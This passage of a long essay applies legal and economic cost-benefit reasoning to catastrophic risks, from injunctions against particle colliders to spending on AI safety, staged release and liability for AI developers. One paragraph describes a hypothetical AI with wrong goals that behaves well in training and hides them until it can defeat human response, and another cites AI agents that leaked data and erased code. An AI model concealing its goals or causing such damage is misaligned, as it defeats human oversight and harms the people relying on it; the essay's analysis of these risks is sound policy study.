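| $600 trillion, Posner's price for extinction | About 1 in 600,000 |
| $24 quadrillion, Parson's lower figure | About 1 in 24 million |
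| $3.87 septillion, Johnson's highest figure | About 1 in 3.9 quadrillion |
| Unlimited | Any chance above zero |

Johnson reached his highest figure by valuing each year of life at $129,000 and assuming that 6 billion people would be alive at any time for the next 5 billion years. He also pointed out that American accident law generally awards nothing for death itself, only for losses such as the suffering of relatives, so the damages for an instant end of the world might be zero. If the harm is unlimited, anyone who alleges a catastrophe and has even the slightest chance of winning gets an injunction, whether against a collider or a vaccine trial.

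The defendant can also claim unlimited harm. Stephen Hawking called the LHC "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out". If CERN's lawyers adopted that claim, both sides of the formula would be infinite, so it would give no answer.

Part of the trouble is that, in the table, refusal is certain to destroy the Earth. The harm should be the loss multiplied by the chance of disaster before the trial ends, assuming that the plaintiff's case is right. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, Posner's $600 trillion becomes $60 billion, and the plaintiff needs a 1.6% chance of winning. If it is 1 in 50 million, the harm is only $12 million and the plaintiff needs a 99% chance. Johnson considered such discounting but argued that the harm was so great that it would usually outweigh the discount. That is true of an unlimited harm, since any fraction of it is still unlimited, but not of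 Posner's figure.

Johnson also showed how easily a lawyer could reverse Posner's calculation for RHIC. By assuming benefits of $350 million a year and pricing each life at $35,000, he turned Posner's loss of $100 million into a gain of $1.1 billion. (The gain falls to about $900 million with Posner's doubling for future lives, which Johnson left out.) Opposing lawyers could each defend their figures as reasonable, and the judge would have little basis for choosing between them.

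Courts have sometimes ruled on dangerous activities without calculating the expected harm. In 1946 a coal company in Kentucky was removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above a railway. The trial judge refused to stop the work because a fatal landslide would have required an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court reversed, saying that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Johnson used the case to show that judges can stop an activity merely because it is dangerous. But a court that applied the phrase literally would also have had to stop the trains, because running them carries some risk of death.

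In November 2008, however, the Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a case about naval sonar and whales, that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A plaintiff who alleges a 1 in a million chance of disaster now loses before the judge compares the harms. The rule defeats most doomsday claims, but taken literally it would also prevent a judge from halting an experiment with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

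### Judging the assessors

A judge who wants to avoid both results needs some idea of how likely a disaster is, and may have only days to form it. John Ellis of CERN suggested that even physicists without training in particle physics might struggle with the paper by Giddings and Mangano.

The usual rules on expert evidence give little help. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges consider, among other things, whether a theory is testable and whether scientists generally accept it. Johnson objected that testing the theory would mean running the experiment the plaintiffs want to stop, and that general acceptance means little when the scientists whose acceptance counts are running it.

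He proposed that judges examine the assessors as they would examine any witness, by asking four questions:

1. How new is the theory behind the safety argument, and how fast is it changing?
2. How many calculations, observations and assumptions could contain a mistake?
3. Might the organisation's culture lead honest people to overlook a danger?
4. Do the assessors stand to gain from a particular answer?

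Johnson treated the newness of the theory as a weakness in CERN's case, because its safety argument about black holes had changed several times in ten years. Ellis called the physics "a fast moving subject", but he also told *Physics World* that the answer to each new speculation "always comes back to the cosmic-ray argument", which dates from the 1980s. KIT, a university in Karlsruhe, explains in its guide to LHC safety that cosmic rays produce the equivalent of more than 10 trillion LHC experiments every second across the universe, and stars and galaxies are still there. The cosmic-ray argument is a good reply to the charge that CERN kept changing its story, but it is less complete for slow-moving black holes, for which the physicists also needed the newer argument from white dwarfs.

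That newer argument depended on eight stars, and for five of them Giddings and Mangano cited a single paper from 2007. Johnson noted that the astronomers who measured those stars could hardly have known that anyone would use their results to argue that a collider was safe. He also described how an LHC magnet failed in a 2007 test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. The director of Fermilab, which had built the magnet, was "dumbfounded" that four engineering reviews had missed the error. The failure shows that capable people can repeatedly miss something simple, though it is not evidence about black holes.

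Johnson's discussion of culture relied heavily on the anthropologist Sharon Traweek, who had studied particle physicists and described a close-knit community that learned to discount outsiders. He also quoted CERN staff. Its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* that officials were instructed to call the probability of disaster zero, not very small. Ellis told colleagues in August 2008 that the best way to end the argument was to get the LHC working, and that within weeks they would know the safety group had been right. But an uneventful start could not have shown this, because even in the fastest case that Johnson took from Giddings and Mangano, a black hole would need about 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

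The physicists had a reason to avoid numbers, since the public easily mistakes an upper limit on a probability for an estimate. Engelen added that under quantum mechanics, even a pen falling through a table has a tiny probability. Johnson accepted the point about limits but thought the pen example was a distraction, because the critics had described a specific way this machine might cause a disaster. He was right about the pen, and the official policy of saying "zero" went further than the evidence.

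On conflicts of interest, Johnson added that Giddings already had approval for a visiting position at CERN while working on the paper. Johnson imagined the scandal if a drug company relied on its own employees to declare a medicine safe. The comparison is fair, although a drug company can find outside experts more easily, since by CERN's count half the world's particle physicists came there for their research. During the RHIC dispute, the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero had suggested that one team assess the danger as objectively as possible while another tried to prove that the experiment was dangerous. This would help even if both teams had to include particle physicists, because the second team would succeed by finding faults.

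In his later chapter, Johnson suggested another test, comparing how experts judge their own experiments with how they judge risks elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from LHC black holes "essentially nonexistent" and was willing to rely on experts about it. Yet she wrote that financial experts had ignored unlikely events and were unreliable because of conflicts of interest. The contrast is a reason to question her more closely, but she was not necessarily inconsistent, because physicists could use billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions as evidence and financiers had nothing comparable.

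Johnson concluded that, on a first look, the record was unfavorable to CERN. He still thought a disaster very unlikely. He took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC, because a judge could question witnesses and obtain documents that Johnson had not seen.

His method leaves out an important part of Ord and colleagues' formula. The four questions help a judge estimate the chance that a safety argument is flawed, but not the chance of disaster if it is. Most large experiments would also do badly on them, because frontier research usually involves new theory and a small group of specialists with careers at stake. Poor answers are therefore a weak reason for a permanent ban but a good reason to get an independent assessment. American judges can appoint their own experts, so a court could have briefly paused the experiment and asked astronomers from outside CERN to check the evidence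 on white dwarfs.

### Environmental review and the worst case

Environmental law offers plaintiffs a more modest remedy, an order making an agency study a danger before going ahead. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations requiring an agency that could not obtain important information at a reasonable cost to describe the worst case and its probability. In 1983 an appeals court applied this rule to a planned oil port at Galveston, Texas, and required the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo.

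Agencies complained that opponents could imagine endless disasters, and the council withdrew the requirement in 1986. Its replacement still covered low-probability catastrophes, but only if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and was not "based on pure conjecture". The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State, and held that the statute had never required a worst-case analysis. It also held that the law forbids uninformed decisions but allows unwise ones, so an agency that has properly studied a danger may still accept it.

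The 1986 wording suited a collider fairly well. The Brookhaven committee had listed four conditions for a strangelet disaster. It thought each one unlikely, but together they explained scientifically how the disaster could happen, and a plaintiff could have argued that this was enough to require a public analysis. Merely asserting that a new machine might cause a disaster would not have met the standard.

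A judge must still decide whether to halt a project while the agency completes its study. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, considered this in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), a case about a planned cargo port on an island in Maine. He reasoned that the harm begins before anyone damages the environment. Once officials have committed money and effort to a project, a later study is less likely to change their minds, partly because of a human "instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein drew on Breyer's argument that this harm should be central to deciding whether to grant an injunction. The argument is closely related to option value, because an early halt keeps open a choice that officials may later be unwilling to reconsider.

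Breyer's argument also makes Posner's formula usable. Suppose cancelling a project would avoid $2 billion in expected damage, and a study has a 10% chance of leading to cancellation before construction begins but only a 1% chance afterwards. Letting construction begin would therefore cost the plaintiffs 9% of $2 billion, or $180 million. If a delay would cost $50 million, under the formula the judge should grant the injunction when the plaintiffs have more than about a 22% chance of winning. To apply the formula to extinction, someone must still put a finite value on the expected damage.

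Such an injunction is most useful early, when people may not yet know about the danger. According to Tan, the government argued that any duty to review the LHC arose in 1997 or 1998, when the United States committed to the project. The usual time limit for suing the government is six years, so it would have expired by about 2004. In 2001, physicists first showed that the LHC might make black holes, and Wagner sued in 2008. Gillmor did not have to decide whether Wagner had sued too late.

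Such suits have since become harder to win. In 2023 Congress amended the statute to exclude projects with little or no federal funding, or with so little federal involvement that the agency cannot control the outcome. The amendment codified the main grounds for dismissing the LHC case. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Council on Environmental Quality to propose withdrawing its regulations. Their removal, which took effect that April, eliminated the passage about unlikely catastrophes and left agencies to follow the statute and their own procedures.

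In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what an impact statement must cover. The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned a railway that would carry oil out of Utah. The court added that a flawed statement does not necessarily require a judge to overturn a project's approval, which makes it harder to get the early halt that Breyer had in mind.

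Another suit against a foreign collider with a small American contribution would probably fail even faster than Wagner's. Opponents of a collider owned by the Department of Energy, as RHIC is, could still demand an impact statement. But the statute now limits the study to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, so they would have to persuade a deferential court that the disaster they fear meets that standard, even though most physicists consider it impossible.

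## Applying the analysis to advanced AI

In 2004 Posner set superintelligent machines aside because they seemed decades away and he had nothing to calculate. Since 2023 several economists and philosophers have tried to do the calculation, following much the same steps he used for the collider. They reach far stronger conclusions, mainly because they start from much higher probabilities.

### Estimates without a natural record

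In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley collected several published estimates of the risk from AI. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 10%, the product of a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. Joseph Carlsmith estimated more than 10% by 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently and severely disempowers humanity. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) took about 1% to represent the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view, which they placed at the very bottom of the range among experts.

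The collider estimates were upper limits that physicists derived from the survival of the Moon and the stars. There has been no comparable natural test of superintelligent machines, so no observation sets an upper limit on the risk they pose. The AI estimates are personal judgements. Shulman and Thornley called them the most speculative of the estimates they used, and noted that researchers' answers in an earlier survey had changed implausibly with small changes in the wording of the questions.

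The surveys have since become more elaborate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks over three rounds. Repeated rounds can clear up misunderstandings, but they cannot make up for the lack of a historical record.

Some of the disagreement is about how a disaster would happen. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, argued that extinction would be much harder to cause than many people believe. A plague that killed 99.99% of people, for example, would still leave about 800,000 alive. Their survival matters a great deal on the total view, but makes almost no difference to a cost-benefit analysis that counts only people now alive. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that economists assume a superintelligence with the wrong goals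 would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. If it might gain more from trade than from conquest, the chance of disaster is lower than the chance of building a machine with the wrong goals.

### What a small cut in the risk is worth

A government can price a reduction in the risk without agreeing on its total size. There are about 340 million Americans, and the Department of Transportation values a statistical life at about $13 million. Cutting everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 lives on average:

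340 million × 0.001 × $13 million = $4.4 trillion

That is $13,000 per person, or $52,000 for a family of four. Many families could not pay that much, and most wage studies deal with risks at least ten times smaller, so the figure may well be lower. Even at half that figure, the reduction is worth more than $2 trillion to Americans alone. Posner's hundredfold cut in the value of life would not apply, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 is far above his threshold of 1 in a million.

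Shulman and Thornley made a similar calculation for a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They thought the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then made cautious assumptions at each step:

1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so such a catastrophe would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. The package therefore cuts each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points.
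2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, its present value is $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. The package therefore passes the test even if future generations are given no weight. With the assumptions Shulman and Thornley thought more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost.

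Shulman and Thornley wanted to show that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism, the view that positively influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. If the loss of future generations matters overwhelmingly, governments should accept almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk, such as paying scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies. Voters would reject such a policy, but they already live under regulations based on cost-benefit analysis. Matheny's asteroid calculation has the problem that Shulman and Thornley describe, because it values the distant future by longtermist standards and then compares the result with what ordinary health programmes spend.

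The weakest number is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley asked readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that differ in whatever people are uncertain about. They thought the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds. This is a judgement, and nobody has measured the package's effect.

Of the roughly $320 billion they itemised in the package, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for pandemic defences. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it reduces the decade's risk by only about 1 in 65,000. But they could justify the pandemic measures by the damage from COVID-19 alone, whereas the case for spending on AI depends entirely on forecasts.

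In estimating the total danger, Shulman and Thornley treat all of Ord's 10% as the chance of at least 5 billion deaths. But Ord's figure covers anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which could include machines taking permanent control without killing anyone. Their estimate may therefore overstate the number of deaths, although this does not affect their assumption about how much the package would reduce the risk.

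### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compared AI risk with the COVID-19 pandemic. He estimated that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, through lower economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so he suggested that similar spending might be worthwhile.

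Jones then used the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, a person should pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. If the danger is spread over two decades, this comes to about 5% of GDP a year.

His two approaches put very different values on a life. In 2020, 4% of American GDP was about $2,600 per person. Dividing that by the 0.3% risk gives roughly $850,000 per life, less than a tenth of the official value, if the sacrifice had removed the whole risk. At this lower value, avoiding a 1% risk over two decades would justify spending only about 0.7% of GDP a year. That is still around $200 billion, so the case for a large budget does not depend on the official value of life.

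The 5% is what it would be worth paying to remove the danger completely, which no known programme could do. Parson's formula for the best level of spending, E = aPL, gives a more useful figure. The lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each are worth $3.4 quadrillion, and a 1% risk spread over twenty years is 0.05% a year, so the expected loss is $1.7 trillion a year. The best budget is $170 billion a year if spending 1% more reduces the remaining risk by 0.1%, but only $17 billion a year if it reduces the risk by 0.01%.

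Jones built a fuller model to allow for this uncertainty and found that, in most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified without placing any value on future generations. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, its timing and the effectiveness of spending. Quality Digest reported that the optimal amount was slightly more than 8% of GDP, but that it was zero in about a third of the scenarios, because the risk was negligible or nothing could be done about it. If the 8% is an average over all the simulations, the average in the other two-thirds is about 12%. Spending 8% would therefore be the wrong amount in many scenarios, though it may still be the best choice available to a government that doesn't know which scenario it faces.

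Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who discussed the paper, stressed that its inputs are hugely uncertain but urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data. Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that even a 1% probability would justify actions that are "economically large and meaningful".

Growiec and Prettner arrived at a higher figure. They calculated that even at LeCun's low estimate of the risk, society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid an AI catastrophe, and they concluded that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But they compared a risky future with one in which abundance is certain, so the 10% is again a price for complete success. It shows how much is at stake but doesn't measure what the next dollar of research would achieve.

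Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis gives a rough check. Shulman and Thornley mention a $20 million programme of AI safety grants from the US National Science Foundation. If that were all the yearly spending on AI safety, it would imply a probability of 1 in 170 million that AI kills all Americans in a given year. If companies and charities brought the total to $1 billion, the implied probability would be 1 in 3.4 million, still about 1,700 times lower than 0.05%, the yearly equivalent of a 1% risk over two decades. At that level of risk, $1 billion would be the right amount only if doubling it reduced the danger by no more than about 0.04%. Anyone who accepts that risk and thinks safety research works better than that should want to spend more, unless the research also makes AI more capable and so brings the danger closer.

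### Disasters short of extinction

Analysts can also start from the cost of a precaution and ask how effective it must be. Jackson and Frelinger (2025) took this approach in a RAND report, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, to examine what must be true for the benefits of different precautions to justify their costs. They considered industrial accidents and disasters on the scale of 11 September as well as extinction.

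The table below applies the logic to a precaution that costs $1 billion a year. The losses are round figures for illustration, except for the $16 trillion, which Shulman and Thornley cite as an estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States.

| Disaster prevented | Loss | Cut in yearly probability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial accident | $1 billion | 100 percentage points, or one certain accident a year |
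| Large terrorist attack | $100 billion | 1 in 100 |
| Pandemic like COVID-19 | $16 trillion | 1 in 16,000 |
| Death of all Americans | $4.4 quadrillion | 1 in 4.4 million |

A precaution against extinction has to reduce the risk by so little that almost any precaution with some effect would pass the test, but nobody could ever observe whether it had an effect. Precautions against smaller disasters have to reduce the risk by more, and officials can compare the required reduction with experience.

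Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argued that policy debates concentrate too much on the extremes of abundance and extinction. Many futures lie between them, in which AI brings large benefits but also frequent accidents whose costs reduce the gains. He could already point to AI agents that had leaked sensitive information, disrupted commercial platforms and erased companies' code. The collider had produced no such series of small failures for people to learn from.

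### Whether to build the machines at all

RHIC's benefits, apart from the value of the knowledge, were at most a few hundred million dollars a year, whereas the possible benefits of AI are large enough that they could offset a substantial risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) examined how much risk those benefits could justify.

In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it before stopping for good. One more year is worth the gamble if:

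value of a year of life / yearly consumption < 10% / 1%

The left side, the value of a year of life divided by annual consumption, is about 6 for Americans today (roughly $250,000 divided by $40,000). Because this is below 10, society should start. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises. Society should stop when it reaches 10.

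How soon that happens depends on η, the term from the Ramsey equation that measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value.

| η | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

A planner with an η of 1 would accept a one in three chance of extinction, while one with an η of 2 would stop in less than five years. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5 and society should never start, whatever η is. The answer therefore depends on modest differences in numbers that nobody knows well, as Posner's did for RHIC.

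Jones gets this result because, when η is 2, people are already fairly satisfied, and even unlimited wealth would raise their satisfaction by only about a sixth. They should therefore accept at most a 14% chance of death to get it. A longer life can justify more risk because it adds years of everything they already enjoy. If AI doubled the remaining life of everyone now alive and changed nothing else, they could accept a risk of up to 50%, ignoring discounting. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* concludes that explosive growth outweighs the danger only if η is close to 1 or people expect large gains in life expectancy.

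The figures depend on what would happen without AI. In the simple model, consumption stops growing when society switches AI off. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a commentary on the paper, allows for ordinary growth without AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. A doubled lifespan also benefits only people who live to enjoy it. Someone who takes the total view must weigh that benefit against all the later generations that extinction would prevent.

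These benefits make maximin much less useful than it was for the collider. The worst result of not building RHIC was the loss of some physics, whereas not building advanced AI leaves people exposed to dangers it might have prevented. Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 3% over a century, so the worst outcome is extinction whether or not anyone builds advanced AI, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either choice.

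Even rough probabilities make it possible to judge whether AI would raise or lower the overall risk of human extinction. If AI eliminated a 3% risk of extinction from pandemics, humanity would be safer on balance if AI added a 2% risk of its own, but less safe if it added 10%.

### What delay can teach

There are options between a ban and an immediate launch. Developers can train a more capable system in stages, test it, and release it to a few users before many, so the option value of waiting could be large. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled the value of waiting for a technology that raises productivity in many sectors of the economy but may turn out to be harmful. In their model, people learn about the danger over time, and if a disaster occurs, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back.

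Acemoglu and Lensman found that adoption should be gradual and should typically speed up over time. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous, which justifies wider use. They also found that if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption. A more powerful system does more harm when it fails, and a sector that can't stop using it has more to lose.

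Without regulation, firms adopt advanced AI too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. A uniform rule helps but is generally not enough, because sectors differ in their potential gains and harms. For example, a regulator might reasonably allow a system to draft advertisements years before allowing it to run a power grid.

Gans (2024) questioned the assumption that waiting helps people learn about AI's harms. If people discover harms only by using AI, slow adoption also delays the discovery, and faster adoption may be better, especially where users can reverse it. Waiting is therefore valuable when the evidence comes from laboratory tests, but when it comes from wide use, people learn more from a small, reversible release than from a pause.

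Neither form of learning works well if a dangerous system behaves safely until it is powerful. Shulman and Thornley describe a system with the wrong goals that would have reason to perform well in training and hide those goals until it could defeat any human response. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous. If a dangerous version would cause a visible accident in 20% of years, ten years without an accident reduce the chance that it is dangerous to about 1%. If it would cause one in only 1% of years, ten years without an accident reduce that chance only to about 9%. The value of staged release therefore depends on tests that could expose a system hiding its goals.

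Delay also leads to deaths that AI would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. The threshold is lower if AI would mostly save old people, because they have fewer years left to lose than the average person killed in an extinction. A year's delay could plausibly meet the threshold if it were spent on good safety work, but an idle year would not reduce the risk.

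The discount rate matters little here, as with any danger a few years away. Even a 7% rate only halves the benefit over ten years in Shulman and Thornley's calculation.

### When others can go ahead

The Department of Energy could have ended the risk from RHIC by switching it off, but no single company or government can end the risk from AI that way. How much one developer can reduce that risk by holding back depends on where the danger comes from.

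Suppose five developers are each about to build a superintelligent machine, and each has a separate 1% chance of making a fatal mistake. The total risk is 4.9%. If one developer stops, the total falls to 3.9%, which removes nearly all the risk that developer would have added. Now suppose instead that the only risk is a 1% chance that nobody can control such machines. If one developer stops, the other four will still build theirs, and the risk remains 1%. It could even rise if the developer that stops is the most careful.

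The number of possible developers also grows. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) modelled actors who compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve, so more actors have a reason to acquire it. A pause by the leading companies therefore gains time, which is most useful if they use it to develop protections that later developers will adopt.

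This weakens the case for acting alone more than the case for safety research. A developer that stops loses its own gains while others continue, but a better method of controlling machines can protect everyone if others copy it. The same point also strengthens the case for agreements. Shulman and Thornley note that a measure costing $1 trillion for a 0.1-point reduction would be too expensive for the United States on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

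Jackson argues that caution may sometimes benefit a country even without an agreement. He compares the competition to a marathon, decided by total benefit minus accident losses. Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from AI but loses $40 billion of it to accidents. A rival that starts three years later with the same gross benefit, but loses only $15 billion a year, will have the larger total net gain about ten years after the first country began. The argument applies to the smaller disasters Jackson has in mind, but not to extinction, because a careless country's mistake would also kill the people of a careful one.

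### Charging for a risk that nobody can insure

Ordinary liability cannot deter developers from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk its developer took. Developers would then have to consider the risk of catastrophe in advance, because they would expect to pay for it through the smaller accidents.

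Suppose a system has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a loss of $1 quadrillion, which makes the expected loss $100 million. It also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a related accident that does $100 million of damage. If courts award $10 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer's expected punitive damages are $100 million, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe.

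The idea applies the Hand formula elegantly and leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know most about the system. But a court would need the probability of the catastrophe to set the damages, and Johnson's account of the LHC shows how poorly equipped judges are to estimate such probabilities. At the probabilities many experts give for AI, the punitive damages would also be far more than any company could pay or insure. If the chance of the catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, they would be $100 trillion.

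American law is a further obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the $10 billion in the example is 100 times the damage. The proposal also relies on a warning accident, so it gives no incentive to prevent a disaster that comes without one.

Heavy liability can discourage useful work too. Gans cites Galasso and Luo (2022), who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. A fall of that size in AI work would be a real loss if AI could save many lives, though liability is meant to reduce dangerous work to some extent. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) were uncertain how well various legal and policy measures would reduce such risks, and surveyed 24 American experts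 to identify the most promising ones.
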